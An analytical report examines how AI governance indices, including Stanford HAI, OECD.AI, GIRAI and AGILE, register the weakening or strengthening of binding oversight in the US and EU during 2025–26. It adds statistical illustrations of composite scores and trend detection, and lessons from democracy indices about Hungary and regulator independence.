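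| The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin | August 2026 | Gain. |

### The federal reversal

According to Stanford HAI, President Biden's order of October 2023 included reporting requirements for advanced models, guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, and initiatives on privacy, civil rights and the workforce. Of these, only the reporting requirements placed a duty on developers, so they were the main binding authority lost when Trump revoked the order. The loss was narrow, but it concerned the most capable systems, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to replace them.

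Stanford counted 59 federal AI regulations for 2024, the only full calendar year the order was in force, and 58 for 2025. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that little had changed.

The two figures come from different editions, so a revision could have hidden a change. The 2026 edition gives no figure for 2024 that would confirm or correct the 59. But it describes the pace as steady through 2025, so it seems unlikely that Stanford revised the earlier figure by much.

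Stanford HAI's count of regulations for 2023 did not fall after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Stanford HAI originally reported 25 regulations for that year and repeated the number in its 2025 edition, which came out after the revocation. The order is almost certainly one of the 25, because it appeared in the Federal Register in November 2023 with "artificial intelligence" in its title.

The reversal added to Stanford HAI's 2025 count of AI regulations. Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed its replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Stanford lists among the year's regulations. The keyword search probably also found the order that revoked 14110, since that order had to identify what it was revoking. Stanford's list includes the December order against state AI laws too.

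The 58 also include the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule revised the licensing requirements for exports of advanced chips and created a new export classification for the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. It was binding and covered some of the most capable systems, but the Trump administration rescinded it after four months. Stanford mentions the rescission at the start of its description but still counts the rule.

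### What changed beneath the steady total

The breakdown by agency shows some sign of the reversal. According to Stanford HAI, the health department issued the most AI regulations in 2024, with 14. The next two agencies issued 7 each, so the Executive Office of the President can't have issued more than 7. In 2025 the Executive Office issued 28. The number of regulations it had no part in therefore fell from at least 52 to 30.

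This large shift from specialised agencies to the White House fits an administration that is directing agencies to remove rules, but it also fits one that is starting many AI programmes. The 28 documents include orders on AI education and on exporting American AI technology, and a researcher would have to read them all to learn how many loosened oversight. Still, the breakdown, unlike the total, gives a researcher a reason to check.

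Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) broke down US federal and EU regulations by approach, relevance, agency and subject. The breakdown by approach might have shown the direction of policy, but Stanford stopped publishing it. In the next edition, the introduction to the US series still listed an analysis of "regulatory intent", although the section contained only totals and a breakdown by agency. The 2026 appendix no longer mentions intent. A breakdown by approach would have been most useful for 2025, when federal policy changed course.

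In the 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI writes that "the direction of federal AI policy changed in early 2025", explains what Order 14110 had required, and describes its replacement as a move towards fewer regulatory constraints. The chapter's overview also mentions deregulation. This account is fair, and readers will not assume that all 58 regulations restrict AI.

But the reversal isn't among the chapter's six highlights. A year earlier, when the number of federal regulations had more than doubled, Stanford wrote in a highlight that it "skyrockets". Stanford seems to choose its highlights partly by the numbers, so a change that leaves the total flat is easier to overlook. Elsewhere in the 2026 report, Stanford HAI does highlight a decline, writing that AI companies "grew less transparent", but most of that drop came from a change in which companies the Transparency Index scored.

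Other country indices gave little or no usable warning of the federal reversal. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator listed the replacement order more than a year late, and the latest component scores from the OECD.AI Index predate the revocation. The United States fell in GIRAI's ranking, but GIRAI's method had changed too much for the fall to count as evidence.

### A safety institute under its old name

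In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, housed at the standards agency NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate put more emphasis on American innovation and national security. Ten months later, Stanford HAI still listed "USAISI at NIST" among the world's fully operational AI safety institutes. The list did use the new name of the British institute, which had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title.

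The mistake probably came from the source, a 2025 survey of institutes by the organisation All Tech Is Human. The mistake matters little for measuring lost authority. Stanford describes these institutes as conducting evaluations and research that governments can use to shape policy, which is different from giving developers orders.

The map that accompanies the list has a more serious limitation. It sorts countries into those with an announced institute, those with an operational one, and those that belong to the international network without having one. A country can advance between categories, but there is no category for an institute that has closed or changed its purpose, so correcting the name would not have changed the map.

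The map's categories also show only whether an institute exists, not whether it has legal powers. Stanford does note in its text that the EU's AI Office combines evaluation with enforcement.

### Old scores in a new report

The same chapter contains four world maps of GIRAI scores, covering data protection, bias, gender equality, and cultural and linguistic diversity. Researchers in 138 countries gathered the data between November 2023 and February 2024, so it was more than two years old when Stanford's report came out in April 2026. Stanford HAI gives the collection dates in the text, but the maps credit GIRAI's 2024 edition and the "2026 AI Index report", so someone who copies a map without the text may think the data is recent.

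The United States and Canada have the highest scores on the map for bias and unfair discrimination. GIRAI's researchers began collecting this evidence just after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included civil rights initiatives. The order may have raised the American score, although GIRAI also credited work by groups outside government. Stanford published the map 15 months after the order was revoked.

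GIRAI's second edition came out three months after Stanford's report, so Stanford couldn't have used it. An index that reuses another's scores adds the other's publication delay to its own. Even if GIRAI had detected the revocation immediately, Stanford's readers would not have seen it until a later report.

In a survey reported in the chapter, Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey asked businesses which regulations influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The share that named the US presidential executive order on AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025, although Trump had by then revoked Biden's order, which respondents presumably meant in 2024. Some respondents in 2025 may have meant the order that replaced it. Others may have kept policies they had adopted because of Biden's order, which would mean that a revoked rule can influence companies for a while. In either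 case, the increase isn't evidence that federal rules had become stronger.

Stanford did record one American withdrawal more systematically. It tracks which countries endorsed the major international initiatives on AI governance between 2019 and 2025. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed them all. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 summit in Paris, and Stanford HAI attributes the American decision to a more deregulatory approach. The declaration was nonbinding, however, and Stanford's data include the refusal to sign it but not the end of a reporting duty.

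### Colorado postpones, Texas narrows

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, was among the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. It requires developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent such discrimination and carry out regular impact assessments, and it lets people appeal AI-driven decisions that affect them. In 2025 legislators tried to narrow the Act, but instead postponed the key compliance dates to mid-2026 to give themselves more time to consider revisions. The duties had still not taken effect when Stanford HAI described the delay in April 2026.

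Texas passed its Responsible AI Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Legislators had removed most of the original bill's duties for private companies. The final version focuses on specific uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour and producing child sexual abuse material.

Colorado delayed a law that already had fixed dates, so its residents had to wait longer for the protections. Texas lost no existing oversight, because the duties that legislators removed had never been law. An index should therefore record the Texas law as a small gain rather than a decline, and note that the state had considered a much larger one.

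The state totals don't distinguish these cases from each other or from cases where a state added new duties for developers. The table combines figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford's report.

| State | AI laws, 2016–24 | AI laws, 2016–25 | A notable step in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 42 | 62 | Required large developers to disclose safety protocols and report incidents |
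| Texas | 5 | 17 | Passed a much narrower AI law than first proposed |
| Colorado | 7 | 11 | Postponed its AI Act |
| Montana | 0 | 8 | Limited government restrictions on computing |

All four totals rose. Texas passed 12 AI laws in 2025, more than any state except California. Montana's total went from zero to eight in the year it made restrictions on computing harder to justify. Colorado added four laws, increasing its total by more than half, while its most important AI law was on hold. The law that postponed it may be one of the four, since an amendment to an AI law is likely to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

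As with the federal reversal, the commentary is better than the data, but inconsistent. Stanford HAI writes in its timeline of 2025 policy news that the Texas law "sets strict rules for high-impact AI", but explains eighteen pages later that legislators had significantly scaled the law back.

### The order against state laws

The December 2025 order directs the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers too burdensome. It also ties some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting AI laws. The order doesn't repeal any state law, and it exempts some areas, including child safety and state governments' own purchases of AI.

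These measures could weaken oversight by leading a court to strike down a law, a state to repeal one to protect its funding, or a legislature to abandon a bill because it expects a lawsuit. The order itself adds one regulation to the count in Stanford's federal series, while the state series is unlikely to show the order's effects clearly.

A California case from before the order suggests what would happen to the state count if the task force won in court. In October 2024, a federal judge temporarily blocked a state law on election deepfakes two weeks after the governor signed it, as Stanford HAI reported in the 2025 edition. That edition counts 42 California AI laws for 2016–24. The 2026 edition counts 62 for 2016–25, including 20 from 2025, so the figure for the earlier years is still 42 despite the injunction. This is reasonable for a count of enacted laws, especially when an injunction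 is only temporary, but it means that California's total doesn't measure how many of its laws officials can enforce.

Abandoned bills would be even harder to detect, because the state series contains only laws that passed. Researchers would have to look at what legislators proposed and why they dropped it.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI in November 2025, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI omnibus on 29 June 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

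Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The AI Act also has a grace period for some systems that reach the market before the duties begin, so the delay could have effects beyond those dates.

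The omnibus tightens some rules as well as loosening others. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that it bans certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause in regulation. An index that recorded the whole omnibus as either tightening or loosening would leave out part of what it did.

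The postponement is also easy to miss in official records. The law's full title, in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), refers to "the simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules" and doesn't mention a delay. A researcher who classified laws by title would probably miss that this one delayed the start of major duties.

Digital Policy Alert, which supplies Stanford's count of G20 laws, recorded the Council's vote promptly but in a form that could mislead. Its entry *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) gives the policy instrument as "testing requirement". The description says that the law sets application dates, but someone who filtered the database for newly adopted testing requirements would find a law that postpones duties for high-risk systems. Three other entries list the same vote as a cybersecurity regulation, a design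 requirement and a business registration requirement. The design requirement entry describes a new prohibition, so a tally of entries would add the ban and the delay together.

The omnibus is unlikely to appear in Stanford's country totals, which leave out the EU. For 2025, the 2026 edition's timeline includes the start of the AI Act's first bans in February, the code of practice in July and the start of duties for general-purpose models in August. It omits the Commission's November proposal to postpone the high-risk duties, although it includes other plans and statements that had no legal force.

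GIRAI stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission made its proposal. GIRAI's second edition came out in July 2026, the month the omnibus took effect, and a foreword credited the AI Act with about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained. Some of those protections can already be enforced, such as the bans that began to apply in February 2025, but any that depend on the high-risk duties cannot be enforced until at least December 2027. GIRAI does not deduct points for this delay, because it gives an adopted law its points whether or not the law's duties apply yet.

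### Europe gains new powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

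This authority is fully binding, and the Commission can exercise it through the AI Office. Stanford HAI reported that the office had over 140 staff at its creation in 2024. The powers cover general-purpose models, which include the most capable systems, so the gain is at least as relevant to oversight as any of the American losses.

No country index has registered the loosening. The latest OECD.AI Index came out in February 2026, Stanford's report in April and GIRAI in July. Our World in Data, which republishes Stanford's count of laws, expects its next update in April 2027. The AI Safety Index, also last published in July, has no indicator for regulators' powers.

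New editions may not register the gain either, because it required no new law in August 2026. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Act set the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce this part of it. The duties had applied to providers since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines. An index that gives credit when a law passes would have recorded the gain in 2024, two years before the Commission could use the power. In GIRAI, EU countries already have the points for a binding law, and could gain more only if researchers counted the Commission's work as a programme.

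The indices missed a gain in European oversight for much the same reason that they missed the delay a week earlier. In both cases, authorities' ability to enforce a duty changed while the number of AI laws stayed almost the same. The indices are therefore not simply biased towards good or bad news about oversight. Stanford HAI did mention the AI Office's enforcement powers in April 2026, in half a sentence about safety institutes, four months before the Commission could use them against the providers of general-purpose models.

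## How far would each kind of score fall in a slow decline?

The events of 2025 and 2026 are imperfect tests, because policies and scoring methods changed together and nobody knows how far a score should have moved. The illustration below therefore uses an invented country, whose losses can be set in advance. All its numbers are assumptions.

### Six years in an invented country

Take the country with the AI Inspection Act. In year 1, developers of large models have four duties there. They must submit models to the inspectorate before release, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and obey provincial rules on AI. Authorities can enforce all four. The government then takes one step a year:

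- Year 2: Parliament postpones the duty to report incidents, which had just begun to apply, until year 8.
- Year 3: A minister raises the computing threshold for the three national duties, and a quarter of the models fall below it.
- Year 4: The finance law cuts the inspectorate's budget by a third, and its enforcement work shrinks in proportion.
- Year 5: An amendment makes inspections advisory, so developers may refuse them.
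- Year 6: A national law forbids provinces to regulate AI and puts nothing in place of their rules.

Every year, parliament also passes three laws that promote AI, such as tax credits for data centres.

Four types of score could follow this country:

- Cumulative count = last year's total + AI laws passed this year
- Annual count = AI laws passed this year
- Weighted composite = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₈*x*₂₈, where each *x* is an indicator's score from 0 to 100 and the weights *w* add up to 1
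- Existence, force and implementation = 100 × the average of (*E* × *B* × *I*) over the four duties

In the last formula, *E* is the share of the original models that a duty covers that year, so it is 0 if the duty is postponed or pre-empted. *B* is 1 if an authority can compel developers and penalise refusal, and 0 if not. *I* is the share of the original enforcement work that authorities still do.

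The composite has 28 indicators, like the OECD's AI Index, but here they all have equal weight. Two of them concern oversight: whether the country has a binding AI law, and whether it has an independent inspectorate. Both start at 100, and the law indicator drops to 50 when inspections become advisory. The other 26 cover matters such as research and skills. They average 60 in year 1 and gain half a point a year, helped by the promotional laws.

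| Year | Step | Cumulative count | Annual count | Weighted composite | Existence, force and implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 | 3 | 62.9 | 100 |
| 2 | Duty postponed | 14 | 4 | 63.3 | 75 |
| 3 | Threshold raised | 17 | 3 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| 4 | Budget cut | 20 | 3 | 64.3 | 50 |
| 5 | Inspections advisory | 24 | 4 | 62.9 | 37.5 |
| 6 | Provinces pre-empted | 28 | 4 | 63.4 | 12.5 |

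The cumulative count, which can never fall, almost triples while the country loses most of its binding authority. The annual count peaks in three of the five years of weakening, because the postponement, the amendment and the pre-emption are all AI laws. It leaves out the other two steps, which were a minister's order and a finance law.

The composite falls by 1.3 points in year 5, but it had already risen for three years, so the drop only returns it to its starting level. It rises again in year 6.

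The fourth score falls every year. In year 4, the inspection duty covers three quarters of the models and the inspectorate does two thirds of its former work, so the duty scores 0.75 × 1 × 0.67, or 0.5. The theft duty also scores 0.5, the postponed duty 0 and the provincial rules 1, so the average is 0.5.

This score does well partly because its inputs match the steps in the example. It also requires facts that the existing country indices don't collect, such as how much inspection work gets done, and it depends on debatable choices. If an advisory inspection counted as half a binding one, the final score would be about 19 instead of 12.5. If the postponed duty had not yet begun to apply, as with the high-risk duties in Europe, the score would have been 75 in both of the first two years. The postponement would only have prevented a rise, so it would have been visible only in a comparison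 with the original timetable.

Multiplying the three factors matters more than their exact values. In year 5, the inspection duty still covers three quarters of the models and the inspectorate still does two thirds of its work, but no developer has to cooperate, so the duty scores zero. If the formula averaged the factors, the duty would keep 47 percent of its points. GIRAI also scores whether rules exist, bind and lead to programmes, but it adds the points, so a country's score falls only slightly when its rules stop binding.

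A finer scale could replace the yes-or-no value of *B*. Prabhakar and colleagues grade enforcement in five steps, from no penalties to a comprehensive range that includes provisions for serious violations. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), an index of governments' legal powers over misinformation, weights each power by severity: 1 for requiring a correction, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. It adds 1 for a component called coverage. A country with all five has 12 points and would lose a quarter of them by giving up fines, or a fifth if the weights were equal. The regional findings were consistent under both weightings, though individual countries' scores can still depend on the weights.

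Real data show similar gaps between activity and legal force. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, one jurisdiction had nine instruments with twenty relevant provisions, but only one of the nine was binding law in force. Brazil, by contrast, had eighteen binding provisions in three instruments. Peru ranked second from last in a composite ranking of the same jurisdictions, yet it has a binding criminal statute that covers general-purpose AI.

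### What an average forgives

In a weighted average, a change in one indicator moves the total by that change times the indicator's weight. If an index weights 28 indicators equally and one falls from 100 to 50, the total falls by 50/28, or about 1.8 points out of 100. The other 27 indicators could cancel this by rising less than 2 points each.

Grouping indicators into components changes their weights. Suppose an index has five equally weighted components. An indicator in a component with four indicators has a weight of 1/20, so halving its score from full marks lowers the index by 2.5 points. In a component with eight indicators, the same change lowers the index by 1.25 points. An index could therefore become less sensitive to the loss of a regulator because its publisher added more indicators to the component on regulation.

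Researchers call this offsetting of losses by gains compensation. It is common, because most composites are weighted arithmetic averages, as *Ratings and rankings* (2011) points out. The alternatives penalise a low score more heavily. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, give a formula that covers the main ones. With equal weights it is:

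*M* = ((*x*₁<sup>p</sup> + *x*₂<sup>p</sup> + … + *x*ₙ<sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

The lower the value of *p*, the more the weakest component matters. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. Suppose four components stand at 90 and the one for regulation then falls to 10:

| Method | Before | After |
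|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 90 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (*p* → 0) | 90 | 52 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 90 | 30 |
| Lowest component (*p* → −∞) | 90 | 10 |

An arithmetic mean of 70 could describe a country with four fairly good components or one with no working regulator. The geometric mean separates these cases better, but mainly after a component has collapsed. Early in a slow decline, the choice between the two means hardly matters. If the regulation component slips from 90 to 80 while the other three stay at 90, the arithmetic mean is 87.5 and the geometric mean is 87.4.

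The geometric mean also lets a gain in one area offset a proportional loss in another. If a country's score for regulation halves and its score for research doubles, the two changes cancel exactly. The method also needs scores above zero, because a 0 on any indicator reduces a country's whole score to 0. The usual scaling between the lowest and highest values gives the lowest country on each indicator a 0.

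The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre illustrate compensation in their handbook with two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14. Raising one of its weak indicators from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 percent, while adding a point to one of the second country's indicators would increase that country's by only 4 percent. A geometric index therefore gives governments more reason to improve their weakest indicators than an arithmetic one does.

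The handbook does not prescribe one method for every index. Its advice is that index makers should:

- decide openly whether gains in one area may offset losses in another
- remember that weights in an average are rates of exchange between indicators, and do not measure their importance
- keep the weights fixed if the purpose is to follow change over time
- test how far the results depend on the weights and the aggregation method
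- break the total down again so that readers can see its parts

The handbook rejects both the arithmetic and the geometric mean when a gain on one indicator should not make up for a loss on another. It suggests comparing countries in pairs, indicator by indicator, and choosing the ranking that these comparisons support best. This stops a research boom from cancelling out a weak regulator, but the comparisons record only which country is ahead, not by how much. If a country's regulation score falls from 90 to 60 while its neighbour stays at 50, it still wins the comparison and the result does not change. This method would therefore make a slow decline even harder to detect.

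A minimum requirement may suit oversight better. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 13 methods for a wellbeing index and found that none met all nine of their conditions, one of which was respect for minimum thresholds. An AI index could cap a country's total score while developers there may legally refuse an inspection. The cap would detect the amendment in year 5 but not the three steps before it.

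### How long a trend takes to show

The scores so far have contained no errors, but real scores vary between editions for reasons unrelated to policy, such as when a new researcher reads a law more strictly or a source arrives late. Suppose a country's true score falls by 1 point a year, and each published score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. About one published score in three would then be off by more than 3 points.

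The usual way to find a trend is to fit a straight line. Smith, in *Statistical Trend Analysis*, gives the basic model:

score in year *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + error

Here *b*₁ is the slope, which is −1 in this example. The standard error of the fitted slope, meaning how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = *σ* / √(sum of (*t* − average *t*)²)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors. For *n* annual editions the sum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, and for biennial editions it is four times as large, because the gaps are twice as long. A common rule, which Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, apply to atmospheric data, accepts a trend as real when the slope is more than twice its standard error.

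| Editions | Years from first to last | Sum | Standard error | Twice the standard error | Below the true fall of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 annual | 6 | 28 | 0.57 | 1.13 | No |
| 8 annual | 7 | 42 | 0.46 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 4 biennial | 6 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.34 | No |
| 5 biennial | 8 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.95 | Yes |

A fall of this size therefore exceeds twice its standard error only after eight annual editions, or five biennial ones spanning eight years. By then the country has lost 7 points in the first case and 8 in the second. Biennial editions take only one year longer because the precision of a slope depends more on the length of the period than on the number of editions. The years needn't be consecutive, and ICES's *Power calculations*, written for monitoring pollution at sea, makes the same assumption.

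Even in the eighth edition, the fitted slope has only about a 56 percent chance of passing the test, because it varies around −1. A 90 percent chance would require eleven annual editions, or seven biennial ones spanning twelve years.

These results rest on several assumptions, and most departures from them lengthen the wait:

- The decline is a straight line. A single step is much harder to find. To distinguish the 1.8-point drop from noise of this size by comparing averages before and after it, an index would need 23 editions on each side.
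- The size of the error is already known. If analysts have to estimate it from the same few scores, they need a stricter test, and the threshold moves from the eighth annual edition to the ninth.
- Errors in different editions are independent. A researcher who misreads a law one year may well misread it the next. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors makes the wait for a trend in monthly data about 44 percent longer.
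- The method stays the same. Weatherhead and colleagues find that a sudden shift, such as a change of instrument, can add 50 percent or more to the time required. If the invented index revised its method halfway through, and nobody knew how far this had moved the scores, it would need 13 annual editions instead of 8.

Halving the measurement error to 1.5 points cuts the number of annual editions needed from eight to five. If the decline is instead slower, at half a point a year, it takes 13 editions to pass the test.

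The figure of 3 points is only an assumption, and a publisher can help readers by reporting its own figure. Transparency International gives a standard error and a confidence interval for each country's score in the Corruption Perceptions Index, based on how much the sources for that country disagree (*Short Methodology Note*). The index has used its present scale since 2012, and fourteen editions later, Transparency International (2026) could identify 50 countries with significant declines.

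The AI indices are much younger. A straight line fits any two scores exactly, so the size of the error can't be estimated from two editions' scores alone. If the OECD.AI Index, which starts with 2023, kept its method and current publication delay, its eighth year of results would come out in early 2032. GIRAI's overall scores are comparable only from the second edition onwards, so at one edition every two years, its fifth comparable score would appear in 2034.

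More editions of an index reduce noise, but they don't add information about things the index doesn't measure. In the invented country, the composite trends upward over the six years as a whole, and a longer series with the same indicators might only make readers more confident in that trend.

### What ranks add and conceal

The main advantage of ranks here is that they can prevent a false alarm. If graders become stricter and every country loses 5 points, all the scores fall but no rank changes. Ranks are also insensitive to extreme values, and most people understand them immediately.

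They do this by discarding the level of each score, so a decline that many countries share looks the same as stricter grading. Suppose the invented country has two neighbours that score 90 and 80 on existence, force and implementation in year 1, and 10 and 5 in year 6. The invented country falls from 100 to 12.5 but ranks first throughout. Shared declines are plausible in AI policy, because governments that compete for investment may loosen their rules together.

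The Corruption Perceptions Index contains a milder real example. New Zealand lost two points in the 2025 edition and fell to 81, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. It still ranked in the top five, according to anticor.world's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025 Published* (2026). Over a decade, the number of countries scoring above 80 fell from twelve to five, so any country ranked sixth at both ends of that decade must have lost points while keeping its place.

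Some scores behave like ranks without looking like them. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, rescale many of their results so that the average country gets 50:

score = 25 × (country's value − average) / spread + 50

If every country's value falls by 10, the average also falls by 10 and no score changes. A country's score can even rise while its value falls. With a spread of 20, a country at 70 scores 62.5 when the average is 60. If the country drops to 65 and the average drops to 50, its score rises to 68.75. Zeng and colleagues exempt results based on surveys and on what they call tools from this method, and the exempt results may include those for legislation. Scaling between the lowest and highest country has the same effect if the publisher recalculates those limits every year, as Stanford does for its Vibrancy Tool.

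Ranks can also exaggerate a decline. If twenty countries lie within 2 points of one another, the 1.8-point drop could move one of them down most of those places, and so could a random error of the same size. Ranks also depend on the aggregation method. In the handbook's worked example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea comes 5th with an arithmetic mean and 16th with a geometric mean, using the same data and weights.

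### Would a large decline show anyway?

A cumulative count of laws does not fall however large the decline in oversight, because laws that abolish oversight also add to the total.

A composite score can't fall by more than the combined weight of the indicators that respond to the decline. In the invented index, two of the 28 indicators concern oversight. If both fell from 100 to 0 overnight, the total would drop by 7.1 points. With random errors of 3 points in each edition, the difference between two editions has a standard error of about 4.2, so even abolishing oversight entirely would cause a drop below the usual threshold of 8.5. If both indicators had reached 0 by year 6, gains elsewhere would leave the published score at 58.0, less than 5 points below where it started.

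The objection is stronger for an index that gives oversight a large share of the total. If regulation were one of four equal components, its complete loss would lower an arithmetic mean by up to 25 points, too large a drop to mistake for noise. The objection also holds for single indicators if the publisher shows them separately, because readers can see an entry change from "independent regulator" to "none" without any statistics.

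The AGILE Index offers some real-world evidence that an index can register a loosening of oversight quickly. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China, in the 2025 edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, and give the repeal of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as their example. Their report appeared in July 2025, less than six months after the repeal.

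It is less clear whether the repeal alone could have changed the order. On the relevant indicator, a country scores 100 points if it has a comprehensive national AI law or order in force, 50 if it has one in preparation and 0 if it has neither. This is one of three indicators on legislation, and legislation makes up at most a third of one of the four pillars. A fall from 100 to 50 would therefore lower the total by no more than 1.4 points before any rescaling, which would change the order only if the scores were close. The appendix also uses the United States as its example of a country that scores the full 100 points because it has a law in force and others in preparation, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation for its fall.

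Even if the explanation is right, the repeal was a single public act that newspapers reported the same day. An index is most useful for detecting losses that people would otherwise overlook, and the AGILE scale has no step for most of these. A country whose law stayed in force would keep its 100 points after a budget cut or a higher threshold. In the invented country, a reader watching the composite would have seen no fall until year 5, after half of the binding authority had gone, and would have seen the score recover the following year.

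## What have indices of democracy and the rule of law shown about detecting gradual decline?

Political scientists have rated countries' democratic institutions for decades, so they faced the problem of slow, lawful decline well before anyone rated AI governance. They still disagree about how to measure it, mostly about whether to count events or rely on expert judgment.

### Laws that look normal one at a time

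Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies constitutions at Princeton, argues that a government can dismantle a democracy by combining rules taken from several respectable democracies. Each rule is unobjectionable on its own, but together they remove the checks on the government's power. She calls the result a "Frankenstate". An assessor with a checklist would pass such a country because it still has elections and a parliament. Scheppele makes this argument in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), subtitled "Why governance checklists do not work", and in a companion essay, *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (2013).

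Her main case is Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the party-list vote. A two-thirds majority could amend the constitution. Within three years, Hungary had a new constitution and more than 400 new laws.

The election law is a good example of the method. Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, and again in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), describes how it worked:

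1. Parliament halved the number of its seats, which meant redrawing every electoral district.
2. The new districts varied in size by up to 25 percent. The opposition suspected gerrymandering, but the government could answer that Germany tolerated the same variation.
3. In Germany, unequal districts hardly affect the overall result, because seats from party lists bring each party's total into line with its national vote. Hungary copied the unequal districts without this correction.
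4. For its own party lists, Hungary used an Italian rule that compensates the winning party.
5. In the 2014 election, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote.

An assessor who compared these rules with other countries' laws one by one would have found a precedent for each.

Fidesz similarly "strengthened" the ombudsman, the state audit office, the election commission and several other public watchdogs by giving their heads longer terms and requiring a supermajority to appoint them. It also removed heads who were not loyal, and it had the supermajority to choose their successors alone. Scheppele points out that abolishing these offices might have exposed Orbán as an autocrat, whereas longer terms seemed to protect their independence.

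Her claim that checklists are "helpless" against such governments is too strong, though. Grigore Pop-Eleches, writing in the same newsletter, noted that Hungary's press freedom score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' liberties, had dropped 13 points out of 100, the largest two-year decline of any country in the 2011 survey. Freedom House still classed Hungary as "Free" overall, and Scheppele reports that it stopped calling the country a consolidated democracy only in 2015. The press freedom score therefore showed the decline within about a year, but the consolidated democracy label took five years to change.

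Orbán's system was also less secure than Scheppele expected. He lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. But the laws outlasted his government, and in ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* she lists the constitutional court, judicial checks and the election law as the first things to repair.

### Independence on paper and in practice

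Many indices record whether a country has an independent regulator, and assessors usually decide this by reading the statute. *The independence of regulatory authorities* distinguishes between this formal independence, a concept from research on central banks, and de facto independence. Even if a statute bars ministers from dismissing the head of an agency, they may still get rid of one who displeases them.

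Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested how closely the two go together. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in fields from competition to food safety. Political interference is hard to observe directly, so they used two stand-ins from the research on central banks:

- Political vulnerability = the share of changes of government after which the agency got a new chief executive within six months
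- Turnover = 1 / chief executives' average time in office, in years

A new Greek government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. This was the only one of the period's five changes of government that was followed by such a replacement, so the regulator's vulnerability was 20 percent. An agency whose heads stay for five years on average has a turnover of 0.2. Hanretty and Koop combined vulnerability and turnover into a score for each agency's actual independence and compared it with a score for the independence granted by its statute.

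The correlation between agencies' scores for formal and actual independence was 0.03, practically zero, so an agency's legal protection was almost no help in predicting how independent it was compared with the others. Formal independence did make a difference once the analysis allowed for other conditions, such as the rule of law and how many parties had to agree before a government could act. The likely explanation is that strong statutes were more common where those conditions were worse.

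Even then, formal independence had a modest effect. A typical difference in the rule of law mattered more than twice as much as a typical difference in the statute. By the study's estimates, moving from the sample's weakest statute to its strongest would close only about half the gap between the Greek financial regulator and its German counterpart. The result is also somewhat fragile, because the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant when Hanretty and Koop counted replacements within nine or twelve months instead of six.

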